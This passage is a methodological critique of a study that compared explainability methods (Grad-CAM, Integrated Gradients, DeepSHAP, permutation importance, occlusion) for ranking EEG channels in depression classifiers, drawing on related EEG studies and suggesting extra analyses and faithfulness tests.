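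Šarčević and Frid therefore supplemented Grad-CAM with input-times-gradient scores, which multiply each value of the signal by its gradient. They don't explain how they combined the two, but the differences between channels must come from the input-times-gradient scores. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline differs from input-times-gradient only in averaging the gradient along the path from zero to the signal, so the tau of 0.93 mainly shows that this averaging hardly changed the ranking.

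Permutation importance gives better evidence of agreement because it uses no gradients. Its tau is 0.89 with Integrated Gradients and 0.87 with the ranking labelled Grad-CAM. These are high values for 19 channels, especially since the scores are fairly even.

Methods can agree closely with each other even when their attributions vary between folds, because faithful methods all reflect the changes from one network to the next. Comparing the methods within each fold, and the folds within each method, would show whether that happened here.

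### Why DeepSHAP differs

DeepSHAP's tau with the other methods is 0.36 to 0.44, so it orders 68% to 72% of the pairs the same way they do. These tau values are more than two standard deviations above chance, so DeepSHAP's rankings are related to the others but clearly different. Šarčević and Frid suggest that they differ because Shapley values rest on different assumptions.

Differences in the set-up could be responsible instead. According to the paper, DeepSHAP was used to explain 4,000 test segments and Integrated Gradients to explain 4,000 true positives. True positives would normally come only from people with depression, but the paper also shows Integrated Gradients profiles for the control group, so the term may cover correct classifications of either group. Under both readings, the Integrated Gradients sample excludes segments that the network misclassified, and the paper mentions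 no such filter for DeepSHAP.

The two methods also use different baselines. DeepSHAP compares the signal with 40 real segments from the training data, and Integrated Gradients compares it with a flat line at zero. An electrode that carries a similar signal in most people could matter a lot when compared with a flat line but very little when compared with another person's recording.

Another study of depression suggests that Shapley methods don't have to be outliers. Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, applied six methods to models that had been pretrained on large collections of EEG recordings, using 19-channel data from 64 people. Every method explained only segments for which the model gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.7. The table lists each method's average Spearman correlation with the other five:

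| Method | CBraMod, controls | CBraMod, depression | EEGMamba, controls | EEGMamba, depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| SHAP | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Occlusion | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.36 | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.22 |

Grad-CAM is the outlier in all four columns and lowers the other methods' averages. Without it, the other five would have a mean correlation of 0.97 and 0.92 for CBraMod and 0.71 and 0.92 for EEGMamba. SHAP also did well when Ma and Wang masked one channel at a time. Its scores had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.96 with the resulting drop in the model's output.

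Ma and Wang used KernelSHAP, which treats the model as a black box, so their study does not test DeepSHAP directly. They also used models with a different structure from InceptionTime, and they blame that structure for Grad-CAM's poor results. Still, the study shows that a Shapley method can agree closely with gradient and perturbation methods on EEG data when they all explain the same kind of segments.

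A study of convolutional networks gave similar results. In *Aggregating XAI-based explanations*, Rejer, Gago and Marozas (2026) trained networks to distinguish 35 people with Alzheimer's disease from 28 controls. The input was an image of channels by frequencies, so plain Grad-CAM could assign scores to channels. The Spearman correlation between LIME and DeepSHAP was 0.55 for the Alzheimer's class and 0.28 for the controls. Grad-CAM's correlations with both methods were between −0.15 and −0.09. It would therefore be surprising if plain Grad-CAM agreed best with Integrated Gradients in the depression study, which is another reason to attribute that agreement to the input-times-gradient scores.

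The study's final step combines all five methods into a consensus, which ranks channels T6, O2, F4, Fz and T4 highest, most of which are over the right side of the head. But Integrated Gradients, the ranking labelled Grad-CAM and permutation importance order the channels almost identically, so the consensus counts nearly the same ranking three times. The high "agreement-confidence" scores of the leading channels are therefore weaker support than agreement among five independent methods would be.

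### What the study supports and what it would need to report

The study supports the conclusion that the networks' attributions spread broadly over the scalp, whichever method produced them. It also gives good evidence that gradients and permutation produce nearly the same average channel ranking. It doesn't establish that DeepSHAP's attributions are more concentrated, that occlusion is more stable because of its windows, or that DeepSHAP ranks channels differently because it uses Shapley values.

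Much of the missing evidence would fit in one table of 475 average scores, one for each combination of the five methods, five folds and 19 channels. From these, a reader could calculate the fold totals, the CoV before and after scaling, the Gini in each fold, and tau or top-k overlap between any two folds or methods. The paper would also need to apply all the methods to the same segments, describe how it obtained a channel ranking from Grad-CAM, and state the depth at which it measured rank agreement and the agreement expected by chance.

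Ekstrøm and colleagues recommend estimating the chance level in two ways, by shuffling the lists and by shuffling the outcomes and repeating the whole analysis. In their leukaemia data, the rankings agreed more after shuffling the outcomes than after shuffling the lists, because different methods tend to pick up the same accidental patterns. For the EEG networks, shuffling the diagnoses and retraining would be the stricter comparison.

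The 475 scores cannot establish whether the attributions are faithful, because testing that requires running the networks again. Rejer and colleagues tested this by setting the top 10% of each attribution map to zero. For the Alzheimer's class, Grad-CAM's maps had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.55 between folds, slightly higher than DeepSHAP's 0.51. But removing the regions that Grad-CAM marked lowered the network's confidence by only 0.035, compared with 0.384 for DeepSHAP. They didn't include randomly chosen regions as a baseline, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM did any better than chance. The same test on the depression networks, with random channels for comparison, would show whether DeepSHAP's different ranking is a better or worse account of the networks.
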